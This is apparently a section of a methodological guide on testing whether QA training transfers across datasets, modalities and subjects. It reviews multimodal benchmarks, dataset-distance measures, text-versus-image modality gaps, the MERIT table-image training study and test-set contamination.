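Three operations join these questions. The main one, "compose", replaces a name in one question with a second question whose answer is that name. Suppose a table question asks when a particular Chris Ellison film came out, and an image question asks which of his film posters shows a man holding a newspaper. Composing them gives a question about the release year of the Chris Ellison film whose poster shows a man holding a newspaper. The answer is 1988. "Intersect" keeps only the answers that two questions have in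 common. "Compare" takes two questions whose answers are both in the table and asks, for example, which answer has the earlier date. Crowdworkers rephrased the resulting questions because they were stilted.

There are 16 question types. Four of them need only one kind of evidence: text, a table, one image or a list of images. Every question has a type label, so a researcher can separately score table questions, image questions and questions that combine tables and images, all on material from the same encyclopaedia. Unlike a single average over the dataset, these scores would show whether training on text raises the table and image scores but not the combined score. That pattern would mean the model has become better at reading each kind of evidence but not at joining them.

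The split controls the source of the evidence better than it controls the difficulty and subject of the questions. A program generated the table questions and people wrote the image questions, so the types may not be equally hard. The fair comparison is therefore between each type's scores before and after training. The subjects are also unevenly distributed, with 36% of the questions about films and 19% about television.

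The text questions pose a more serious problem for systems trained on HotpotQA, because 4,733 of the 12,623 that Talmor and colleagues collected came from that dataset. Some of MultimodalQA's text questions are therefore reworded training questions, and others contain a training question as one of their parts. Nine of the 16 question types include a text question. The other seven use only tables and images, so they avoid this leak.

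ManyModalQA is simpler, because each answer comes from one modality and is a single word. Hannan and colleagues collected 3,789 text questions, 3,528 table questions and 2,873 image questions. They wanted systems to apply skills learned from other datasets, so they supplied only 2,036 questions for fine-tuning and kept the rest for development and testing. Although those questions are meant for fine-tuning, a system that uses them is no longer taking a held-out test. The images come with captions, which Hannan and colleagues added to help crowdworkers write less obvious questions. They removed questions that the caption alone could answer, but a model that reads text well may still get help from the caption on an image question.

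Crowdworkers wrote WebQA's questions from either captioned images or text snippets, so it too allows separate scores for images and text. Its reference answers are full sentences, unlike those of the other datasets in the table. HybridQA has no images, and its questions require both a table and the passages linked to it, which makes it a useful middle step between a text test and a pure table test.

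### Changing one thing at a time

A good order is to test first on a new dataset with the same modality and kind of source as the training benchmark. The researcher then changes the modality but keeps the subject matter, and in a separate test changes the subject matter but keeps the modality, before changing both together. This order leaves fewer possible explanations if the gain falls at any step.

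The choice of held-out dataset affects how easily a poor result can be explained. Wang and colleagues trained a table-reading model on WikiTableQuestions, HiTab and TabFact, then tested it on two datasets from other fields, AIT-QA and FinQA. AIT-QA has 515 questions about tables from the airline industry. A poor result on it would point fairly directly to the unfamiliar subject or layout, because the evidence is still a table. A poor result on FinQA could have the same cause, but it could also come from the paragraphs around the table or the calculation that most questions require.

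Testing all four combinations of old and new subject with old and new modality also makes it possible to check whether the two changes affect the gain from training independently. Suppose training adds 8 points on a new text dataset about familiar subjects, 5 on tables about familiar subjects and 6 on text about new subjects. Changing the modality reduces the gain by 3 points, and changing the subject reduces it by 2. If the two act independently, the gain on tables about new subjects should be 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 points. A gain of zero would mean that the combination is harder than expected from the separate changes, which neither single-change test could reveal.

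Published datasets rarely fit this scheme neatly. Two datasets that differ in their type of evidence usually also differ in who wrote the questions, and often in answer format. One remedy is to construct the missing combinations.

### Measuring how far apart two datasets are

VQAv2 and VizWiz differ in both their photographs and their questions. VQAv2 pairs clear COCO photographs with questions that crowdworkers wrote to defeat a "smart robot". In VizWiz, blind people took the photographs, which are often of poor quality, and asked conversational questions about what they needed to know. When a model trained on VQAv2 does badly on VizWiz, either difference could be responsible.

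Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues (2021), in *CrossVQA*, separated them. They trained a model to write questions and answers in the style of either dataset, then ran it on photographs from both and from a third collection, Open Images. People discarded irrelevant questions and corrected wrong answers. Akula and colleagues then tested three models trained on VQAv2. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still instructive. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

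| Photographs | Question style | ViLBERT | VisualBERT | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | VQAv2 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| VQAv2 | VizWiz | 57.8 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| Open Images | VQAv2 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 38.6 |
| VizWiz | VQAv2 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 25.0 |

Changing the question style lowered scores by between 3 and 10 points, while changing to VizWiz photographs lowered them by about 36. Akula and colleagues concluded that image shifts matter more than language shifts. Part of the larger drop must come from the photographs' poor quality, which would lower any model's score, so the loss of 15 to 22 points on Open Images is a fairer estimate of the effect of changing images. Poor quality can't explain the whole drop, though, because a ViLBERT model with further training on VizWiz also did badly on photographs from VQAv2 and Open Images. The finding covers two question styles in English and three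 photograph collections, and wouldn't necessarily hold for questions that require a different kind of reasoning.

To confirm that the generated questions had the intended style, Akula and colleagues measured the distance between sets of questions by their word frequencies. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two word distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

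where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)), summed over all words w. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions with no words in common. Real VQAv2 and VizWiz questions were 0.57 apart. The generated VQAv2-style questions about VizWiz photographs were only 0.11 from real VQAv2 questions. Anyone can compute this number for a pair of text datasets in minutes, but it reflects wording only. Two questions can share most of their words and need quite different reasoning.

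Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, used a measure that also works for images. A pretrained network turns each photograph, question or pair of the two into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. From the VQAv2 training set, Huang and colleagues computed the mean embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embeddings vary. The distance of a test item with embedding z from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance,

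d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

This measure gives more weight than ordinary distance does to deviations in directions where the training items hardly vary. The dataset's distance is the average of its test items' distances.

Huang and colleagues grouped nine test sets into six near and three far ones. The near sets are variations on VQAv2: two with objects edited out of the photographs, one with rephrased questions, one with a different balance of answers (VQA-CP), one with counterexamples to common shortcuts and one with questions that people wrote to defeat a model. The far sets are TextVQA, which requires reading words in photographs, VizWiz, and OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. The team fine-tuned PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on VQAv2 and tested it on all of them:

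| Test set | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 54.4 | 86.3 | 31.9 |
| Near sets, average | 45.7 | 75.1 | 29.4 |
| TextVQA | 14.9 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| OK-VQA | 28.6 | 48.3 | 19.7 |
| VizWiz | 16.8 | 22.9 | 6.1 |

Training improved results on every dataset, and by almost as much on the near sets as on VQAv2. The far sets gained 17.7 points on average, but gains ranged from 6 points on VizWiz to 27 on TextVQA, so transfer varied widely even among datasets classed as "far".

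Distance predicted accuracy reasonably well, with correlations of −0.74 for photographs, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the two together. With only about ten datasets, the differences between these figures mean little. Huang and colleagues also found that the questions' distance grew more than the photographs' did from the near datasets to the far ones. This is compatible with Akula and colleagues' result, because a large shift does not necessarily lower accuracy much.

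A distance also depends on the network that computes the embeddings. The distances grew clearly from near to far sets with PaliGemma's own embeddings, but much less with separate image and text networks. Of the two sets with edited photographs, the one whose edits changed the right answer had the lowest distance of all, yet the model scored only 69.4% on it, compared with 94.4% on the other. Distances are useful for ordering tests and spotting nearly identical datasets, but they can't replace the tests.

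### When "out-of-domain" means very little

Researchers often call a test out-of-domain even when it closely resembles the training data. In *Beyond Stochastic Exploration*, Hao, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, all of which require combining facts from Wikipedia. Their out-of-domain tests, Bamboogle, Frames and MoreHopQA, also consist of text questions that require combining facts. MoreHopQA was built by adding a further step to questions from the same three datasets used for training.

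Even this mild shift made the gains from training much smaller. Averaged over the three training datasets' test questions, standard RL raised the F1 of a seven-billion-parameter model from 37.8, with search but no training, to 54.2. On the out-of-domain datasets, F1 rose only from 31.3 to 34.4. Hao and colleagues' own method reached 60.6 and 38.2. These results are useful for judging performance on new datasets of a familiar kind, but not on new subjects or new forms of evidence. Hao and colleagues also report gains in mathematics as "cross-task" generalisation, but they trained on 45,000 mathematics problems to get them. The training method therefore worked on a second task, but the gains did not require anything learned from Wikipedia questions to carry over to mathematics.

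FRAMES-VQA has similar weaknesses. Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP by re-dividing VQAv2's training and validation questions, and it is a hard test only for a system trained on VQA-CP's own training part. PaliGemma was trained on VQAv2's ordinary training set instead, and it scored 86.2% on VQA-CP, almost the same as on VQAv2. Some of the test questions must have been in its training data, because VQA-CP's test part has 219,928 questions and VQAv2's validation set has only 214,354. OK-VQA's photographs come from COCO, as VQAv2's do, although Huang and colleagues describe all three far sets as having different image sources from VQAv2.

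Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2022) argue in *VLUE* that most datasets for testing image-and-text models used photographs from COCO or Visual Genome, and that developers had pretrained nearly all the models on captioned photographs from the same two collections. Switching between these datasets changed the questions, but the photographs still came from collections used in pretraining. Leaving the exact test photographs out of pretraining wouldn't fully solve this, because the remaining photographs come from the same distribution.

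Zhou and colleagues therefore collected new questions about photographs from MaRVL, a collection that native speakers of several languages assembled to represent their own cultures. They asked crowdworkers to follow VQAv2's mix of question types and to use only the 3,129 answers that most models could produce. All eight VQAv2-trained models they tested scored between 23 and 27 points lower on the new questions. The ranking also changed, with METER moving from third on the original test (77.7%) to first on the new one (53.8%).

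The photographs probably don't account for all of that drop. VQAv2 has ten people's answers to each question and gives full credit for any answer that at least three of them gave. The crowdworkers for the new test wrote only one answer to each question, so a reasonable alternative could count as wrong. The change in ranking is harder to explain by scoring, since all the models were scored the same way, but the models were close together on both tests. Whatever the size of the drop, using four sets of questions about COCO photographs varies the style of question but tests a system on only one source of photographs.

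Stating how a held-out dataset differs from the training benchmark is more informative than labelling it "out-of-domain". For example, "two-step questions about Wikipedia, written by different people" accurately describes a mild test. If nearly the same description fits all of a study's held-out datasets, adding a different kind of dataset would be more useful than adding another similar one.

### A selection for a system trained on HotpotQA

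Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that training on HotpotQA makes a model better at combining two facts in any format. Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions using Wikipedia text, and the answers are short. The held-out datasets should change these features gradually while still requiring the model to combine two facts.

| Dataset | Evidence | Main changes from HotpotQA | When to use it |
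|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia text | Dataset | During development |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia text | Dataset, and one fact is usually enough | During development |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia tables and text | Dataset and modality | During development |
| MultimodalQA, seven types without text questions | Wikipedia tables and images | Dataset and modality | During development |
| TAT-QA | Financial tables and text | Dataset, subject and partly modality | Once, at the end |
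| DVM-Car QA | Car photographs and tables | Dataset, subject and modality | Once, at the end |

MuSiQue chains single-fact questions into longer ones, so it tests the same skill as the training benchmark with questions made in a different way. Bamboogle would also fit, but it has only 125 questions, so an accuracy near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 1,500 questions, the number Fisch and colleagues aimed for, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

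Natural Questions is a control because most of its questions need only one paragraph, so training in combining facts should help less there than on MuSiQue. If both scores rise by the same amount, the model has more likely learned to read Wikipedia or give short answers than to combine facts. MultimodalQA allows the same kind of check for tables and images, because three of the seven remaining question types need only one kind of evidence.

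TAT-QA combines tables and text, as HybridQA does, but its subject is finance. Its annotators recorded whether each answer came from the text, the table or both, so the researcher can use the text questions to test a familiar modality on a new subject. The annotators also marked which answers require calculation. The researcher should score those questions separately, because training on HotpotQA doesn't teach arithmetic. FinQA would be a poorer choice because most of its questions require calculation.

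DVM-Car QA differs most from the training benchmark, though one of its tasks has the same structure as many HotpotQA questions. The model uses a photograph to identify a table row, then looks up a second fact in that row. The researcher should choose this task as the main one in advance, since the counting and averaging tasks also test arithmetic. The untrained base model should also be able to recognise a car's colour, because a model that can't read the photographs would fail for a reason other than poor generalisation.

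Four of the six datasets still draw on Wikipedia, as HotpotQA does. Following the MRQA rule about passages, the researcher can list the articles used in HotpotQA's training questions and separately score any test question that relies on one of them. If the gain appears only on those questions, the model has probably learned facts from the articles. The researcher can use the development questions of the first four datasets to settle the prompts and the program that reads the answers. TAT-QA and DVM-Car QA should stay unopened until the prompts and program are final, because adjusting the prompt after seeing their scores would turn them into development data.

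## Presenting tables and images to the model

A model trained on HotpotQA has only received questions and paragraphs. Before testing it on a dataset such as DVM-Car QA, the researcher has to decide how to present the table and the photograph, and this choice can change the score more than the training does.

### Four routes into the model

Suppose a printed page contains the table below. The heading "Pupils" spans both year columns, and grey shading on the Hill Road row marks a school due to close.

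| School | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 210 | 198 |
| Hill Road (shaded) | 164 | 171 |

If the researcher has a digital copy, a program can produce a serialised table, which is the table written out as a line of text: `header : School | 2024 | 2025 row 1 : Mill Lane | 210 | 198 row 2 : Hill Road | 164 | 171`. This preserves each number's row and column but loses the shading, and it also loses the heading "Pupils" unless the program copies it into both column names. HTML can record spanning headings and colours, but Markdown has no standard way to do either.

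A second option is to have another model describe the image in a one-sentence caption. This suits photographs better than tables. "A table of figures for two schools" would be a fair caption here, but it leaves out all the numbers.

Text recognition extracts the printed words and numbers from an image, so it needs no digital copy. It may misread 171 as 177 or put a number under the wrong year, and it normally does not capture shading.

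The last approach gives the model the image itself. A visual encoder, a network that processes images, turns patches of the image into visual tokens, which the language model receives along with the question. This preserves the shading and layout unless the image has been shrunk too far, but the model has to find and read the cells on its own.

| Route | "Which school had more pupils in 2025?" | "How many pupils did the school due to close have in 2025?" |
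|---|---|---|
| Serialised table | Answerable | Only if the program records the shading |
| Caption | Not answerable | Not answerable |
| Text recognition | Answerable if the digits and columns are right | Not answerable |
| Image | Answerable if the model can read it | Answerable if the model can read it |

Errors in converting tables to text are easy to miss. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a table can lose cells or shift its columns and still be valid text, so the model reasons confidently from the wrong values.

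### When the converter takes the test

*Unifying Text, Tables, and Images for Multimodal Question Answering* (Luo, Shen and Deng, 2023) presents UniMMQA, a system that converts tables and images into text. It extracts any words in an image, writes three captions for the image, and serialises tables with numbered rows. Another model adds a sentence about how the pieces of evidence relate. T5, a text-only language model, then answers the question from the combined text.

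The scores are now history, but they show how much depends on the converter. Luo and his co-authors replaced the serialised tables with sentences built from a template and left the rest of the system alone. These are the exact-match scores on MultimodalQA's development questions, in per cent:

| Version of T5 | Serialised tables | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.9 | 41.6 |
| Large | 71.3 | 47.7 |
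| 3B | 75.5 | 52.1 |

Replacing serialised tables with template sentences lowered scores by between 23 and 26 points. Moving from the smallest T5 to the largest raised scores by much less, 7.6 points with serialised tables and 10.5 with template sentences. The largest model with template sentences scored 16 points lower than the smallest with serialised tables.

One question asked which blonde high jumper had cleared 1.91 metres at a 2007 competition. The template included the columns for position, country and athlete but left out height, so T5 could not identify the right row and named the winner, who had jumped 2.02 metres. Captions can also omit the information needed to answer a question. The system answered "town" when asked what crosses the river in a certain city, because its only caption described water with a town in the background. It answered correctly when given three captions,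 which mentioned a bridge. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their captions still miss details such as the number of objects. If a caption says only "a brick school building", the system cannot tell from it how many floors the school has.

Suppose a researcher trains T5 on HotpotQA, then tests it on questions about photographs that these converters have turned into captions. T5 receives text both times, so its input modality never changes. A higher score would mean T5 had become better at using captions, and a low score might mean only that the captions lacked the answers. Both results matter to anyone planning to use the whole system, but neither is evidence that a skill learned from text carries over to images. The researcher should at least give the base model and the trained model identical converted inputs. It also helps to have people answer a sample of the questions from the converted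 text alone, which gives a rough ceiling for the score.

UniMMQA's scores on text, table and image questions partly reflect how hard each kind of material is, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of modality. With the largest T5, UniMMQA scored highest on text questions in MultimodalQA (76.2%, against 73.8% for images and 73.4% for tables) but lowest on them in ManyModalQA (40.9%, against 49.8% for images and 58.0% for tables). ManyModalQA has long, complicated passages and tables of only a few rows.

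### The same question in two forms

A paired test removes that difference in difficulty. The model gets the same question and the same content twice, once in each form, and the difference in accuracy is the modality gap. If the model answers b of n questions correctly only as text, and c of them correctly only as an image, then

gap = (b − c) / n.

If a system answers 1,000 questions in each of two forms, and gets b = 120 right only in one form and c = 40 right only in the other, the accuracy gap is 8 points, although the form changed whether the answer was correct on 160 questions. Researchers should report b and c as well as the gap, because McNemar's test, a significance test for paired answers, depends on how unevenly those 160 questions are split.

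To study transfer, the researcher runs the paired test before and after training. If training raises the text score by 10 points and the image score by 2, most of the gain did not carry over to images. The gap between the two scores is not enough to measure transfer, because it can shrink when the text score falls as well as when the image score rises.

The difference isolates the effect of modality only if nothing else changes between the two forms. Three studies from 2026 show that this is hard to achieve.

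### Text shown as pixels

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on seven benchmarks. They presented questions as text, as an image of that text, and as an image with the instructions typed separately. In two further conditions the model transcribed the image before solving the problem, either in a single response or in two steps, with its transcription coming back to it as an ordinary text question. These are the accuracies of five of the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in per cent:

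| Model | Text | Image | Transcribe and solve in one response | Transcribe, then solve separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 75.9 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the problem was presented as an image instead of text. It could read the image and do the arithmetic, since it scored 94.8% from its own transcriptions. But it wrote much less working for images, with responses averaging 32 characters compared with 617 for text. Pixtral-12B wrote almost no working in either format, so the small gap between its text and image scores doesn't reflect an ability it showed only when the prompt made it transcribe first.

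Sun and co-authors also classified 5,245 wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge were nearly the same. They conclude that image input discourages models from reasoning step by step, and that poor reading is not the main cause. The response lengths are better evidence for this than the error shares, because a share can stay the same while the number of errors grows.

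Details of presentation had large effects on accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the image contained both the problem and the instructions for formatting the answer, but 4.5% when the formatting instructions were given as text alongside the image. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, although the two models checked on transcribing it got at most 6.1% of words wrong.

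Results were different for images of real documents. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better from images of the original pages than from extracted text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many such pages in training. The comparison is not exact, however, because a page image also shows layout and figures. For SQuAD, the team used screenshots of Wikipedia pages, whose wording can differ from the passages in the dataset. GPT-5.2 scored 94.0% on the screenshots and 97.5% on the text. When the team turned the original passages into images and kept the instructions as text, accuracy was on average 5.1 points higher than with text alone. Some of the gap between screenshots and text on SQuAD may therefore come from differences in content.

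Based on this diagnosis, the team collected a model's own correct worked answers to text questions and trained the same model to produce them from images of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, with its text score almost unchanged. The visual encoder stayed fixed during this training, which fits the view that reading was not the obstacle. But training only the encoder also raised the score, to 85.3%, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

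Some of the benefit of training carried over to other benchmarks. After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on images of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Its MMLU text score also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%, so it had learned something more general than how to handle images. The gap between text and image scores should be reported alongside both scores, because it can shrink when the text score falls. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU reduced its gap on that benchmark from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its text score fell by 6.2 points, while its image score rose by only 0.7.

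### Words replaced by pictures

Reading printed words is only a small part of understanding images. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual words in MMLU questions with generated pictures. For example, a picture of playing cards might replace the word "cards". The benchmark has 1,516 questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

A question was kept only if a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered the text version correctly, failed when the chosen words were missing, and succeeded again when captions of the pictures replaced those words. This filter is meant to ensure that the words are needed to answer the question and that the pictures convey them.

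All 42 models tested did worse with pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably narrow the gap, so short answers are probably not the main problem.

Two controls on nine of the models help to explain the loss. In the first, the team restored the words and added blank white images of the same size, to see whether the extra visual tokens alone did harm. In the second, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word. These are the accuracies of four of the models, in per cent:

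| Model | Text | Text plus white images | Printed words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

White images changed no model's accuracy by more than a point. The gap then divides into two parts:

text − pictures = (text − printed words) + (printed words − pictures).

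For GPT-4.1 this is 16.4 = 1.9 + 14.5, so nearly all the loss came from having to recognise what a picture showed. For six other models, recognising pictures accounted for at least 72% of the gap. LLaVA-OV-7B and one other weak model lost almost everything at the earlier step. They could not use printed words in images, so their scores on pictures are weak evidence of whether they recognise objects.

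Pictures are imperfect substitutes for words. Two people who chose what each picture represented from four options were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. A question with several pictures therefore has a fair chance of including at least one that is unclear, although the surrounding words often help. Gemini 3 Flash's small loss suggests that most of the questions remained answerable. The results also depend on the filter. When Hua and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filtering model, nine models kept the same ranking, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. Rankings from this test are therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of any gap.

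Training on questions with swapped pictures reduced one model's gap to 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same questions as text.

### The gap depends on the test as well as the model

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took 1,500 questions from existing benchmarks, 1,000 of them about a picture, and presented each question both as text and as an image of the text. Any picture stayed in a separate image, so the printed question could not cover part of it.

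Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 81.9% with text and 80.3% with images of text, a drop of 1.6 points, or 24 questions. GPT-5.2 dropped 11.7 points, from 69.5% to 57.8%. Both models have since been superseded, but they show that leading models of the same period can differ greatly in how much their scores drop when text is shown as an image. Model size did not explain the difference, because the seven-billion-parameter MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost only 0.3 points.

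GPT-5.2's results also differ between VISTA-Bench and *Reading, Not Thinking*. On the 500 VISTA-Bench questions without a picture, which come from MMLU, its score fell from 83.2% with text input to 70.2% with image input. On the full MMLU in *Reading, Not Thinking*, it fell only from 92.3% to 90.9%. The text scores alone differ by nine points, so differences in the selection of questions, the prompts or the model's settings must have affected the results. The modality gap depends on these conditions as well as on the model, so a figure from one study can't be applied to another.

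Liu and co-authors also tried to get round the problem with text recognition. They converted the question images to text with three programs and gave the results to Qwen3-VL-8B, which had scored 59.1% on the original text and 52.3% on the images. It scored 56.0% with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and 55.3% with DeepSeek-OCR. With Tesseract, an older program, it scored 33.2%, far below its score on the images. As with UniMMQA, the choice of converter changed the result more than the choice between text and image did. Liu and co-authors take the 3.1-point gap between the best converter and the original text as a sign that something beyond recognition is involved, but errors left in the converted text could explain it equally well.

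### MERIT: training on pictures of tables

The studies so far mostly used images of sentences or single objects. MERIT, published in October 2026, applies the same questions to tables and then trains a model on the answers.

Jiang and colleagues first ran a diagnostic on FinQA, whose questions require calculations from company reports. They connected two visual encoders in turn to the same language model. One was a general encoder, and the other had the same design but was trained further on documents and tables.

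| Encoder | Table as an image | Needed facts supplied as well |
|---|---|---|
| General | 57.8 | 79.8 |
| Trained on documents and tables | 72.2 | 79.6 |

Changing the encoder raised accuracy by 14.4 points. When the model also received the "gold facts", the pieces of evidence that the dataset marks as necessary, the two versions did equally well. The language model could therefore reason about as well with either encoder, and the difference came from extracting evidence from the image. With gold facts, the model doesn't have to choose the right cells or read them, so the remaining 7.4-point gap, between 72.2% without gold facts and 79.6% with them, could come from errors in either step. Even with gold facts, the model answered about 20% of questions incorrectly.

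Jiang and co-authors then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages:

1. They trained the visual encoder on 183,766 examples, most of which involved reconstructing a table from its image, finding a cell by position, or identifying the colour of a cell.
2. They trained the language model by SFT on 8,025 worked answers, which cite the row, column and value of every cell used. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and GPT-5.5 rejected those with errors.
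3. They used RL on 10,000 questions, with rewards for the final answer, the cited cells, the calculation and the format.

The reward for cited cells was 2m / (p + r), where p is the number of cells the model cited, r is the number in the reference, and m is the number that matched in row, column and value. For example, if the model cited four cells, including both cells in a two-cell reference, the reward was 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

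The questions in the second and third stages came from five datasets: TABMWP (mathematical word problems), WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA, TabFact and InfoTabs. On their test questions, with tables given as images, average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 85.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from SFT, which reached 84.5% on its own. Training only the encoder improved its scores on tests of table reading, but answer accuracy stayed at 76.1%. In the full sequence, encoder training added about one point. The 14-point effect in the diagnostic did not reappear, possibly because Qwen3-VL-8B already had a better encoder than the general one used there.

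The final model averaged 83.4% on these tests when given serialised tables, 85.5% when given images and 86.7% when given both. Jiang and co-authors conclude that images supply evidence that serialisation loses. Images had their largest advantage on WikiTableQuestions, where the model scored 64.7% from text and 72.9% from images. But Qwen3-8B, a text model with no table training, scored 76.2% from text on the same dataset, so the serialised tables evidently contained enough information to do well. The trained model's lower text score is probably due more to its having learned from images than to information lost in serialisation.

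The team tested transfer on five further datasets without any more training. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training, and the last column gives the gain for a text-only comparison. For that comparison, the team applied the same SFT and RL to Qwen3-8B, using serialised tables.

| Dataset | Before | After | Gain | Gain of the text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 67.4 | 68.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
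| FinQA | 48.6 | 47.6 | −1.0 | 12.6 |
| FinMMR | 33.0 | 48.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| TableVista | 69.5 | 70.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| MMMU-T | 42.8 | 38.6 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 52.3 | 54.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The average gain of 2.6 points on the held-out datasets comes entirely from FinMMR, a set of financial calculation questions. Accuracy on the other four held-out datasets fell by an average of 0.6 points. The average gain on the five training datasets was 9.4 points, so little of the improvement carried over to the held-out data.

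Jiang and co-authors emphasise that MERIT finished 12.5 points ahead of the text-only model. But it started 14.6 points ahead, so the text-only model gained 2.1 points more from training. The gap in final scores mostly reflects the difference between the two base models. Deng and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between models trained on different table data.

The transfer test also measured more than image reading, because the models received each table's image together with a text version, which a converter produced for three of the datasets. FinQA was not entirely new, since the team had used it to design the method and it resembles TAT-QA in subject. The encoder training included 50,000 question-answering examples from a larger collection called MMTab, so anyone repeating the test should check that none came from the five held-out datasets.

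### Telling a failure to read from a failure to reason

The most common cause of wrong answers varies with the material. Jiang and co-authors sorted the errors that the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B made on table images, including a set about coloured cells. Of 405 errors, 167 came from misreading content, position or colour, and 199 from faulty reasoning about the right evidence. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs, scans and screenshots of tables that people had posted online, many of them dense or skewed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.9% of the 928 questions correctly, and none of the other 20 models reached 50%. For nearly all the models examined, most errors came from finding the wrong cell or misreading the right one.

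Sorting errors by hand is slow, and a wrong answer without any working gives little to go on. The studies above suggest a more direct method, which is to give the model the same question in up to four forms, each leaving it less to do:

| Form of the evidence | If this is the first form that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| The image | There is no failure to explain |
| The model's own transcription of the image | It can read the image but doesn't make full use of it when answering directly |
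| A correct text version of the whole table | It misread or misplaced something |
| Only the facts needed, as text | It read the table but chose the wrong cells |

If the model fails on all four, the likely causes are faulty reasoning, missing knowledge, or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's trouble with GSM8K would show up in the second row, and most of the difference between the two encoders on FinQA would show up in the third or fourth.

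Transcription prompts need care because asking a model to transcribe first can lower its accuracy. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 96.5% to 68.2% on GSM8K. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so the pattern over several hundred questions is more reliable than the diagnosis of any single one. A blind baseline, the score with the evidence withheld, helps identify questions that the model can answer without the evidence.

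Photographs have no exact text version, so the third form can't be used for them. The researcher can instead ask separately about each thing the model has to see. For DVM-Car QA, that means asking for the colour of the car before asking for the price in the matching row. In a similar comparison in WildTableBench, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified colours in tables 66.7% of the time but counted cells of a given colour correctly only 27.5% of the time, so recognising the colour can't have been its only difficulty.

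Testing the model on every form of the input before and after training shows where it has improved. If training on HotpotQA raises the score when the model gets only the needed facts, but not when it gets the image, the model has become better at combining facts but still can't extract them from the image. The low image score alone would have looked like a failure to generalise.

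## Ruling out leaked questions and answers that need no evidence

A model can score well on a held-out dataset because it has seen the questions before, or because it can answer them without the table or photograph. "Held-out" means only that the dataset was left out of the training under study. Training a model on HotpotQA exposes it to no TAT-QA questions, but the base model's developer had already trained it on a large part of the public web, which may contain TAT-QA's test questions, rewordings of them, or the company reports they ask about.

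### Copies, near equivalents and practice

Suppose a test question shows the table of pupil numbers from the previous section and asks which school had more pupils in 2025. An exact copy would be the same question and table in the training data. A near equivalent would ask the same thing in other words, such as "Was Mill Lane or Hill Road larger in 2025?" Practice would be many other training questions that ask which of two rows has the higher number. Practice can teach a real skill, but if the skill works only on one benchmark's questions, that benchmark's score overstates what the model has learned.

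Exact copies of test questions in the training data have the clearest effect on scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text to which they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum.

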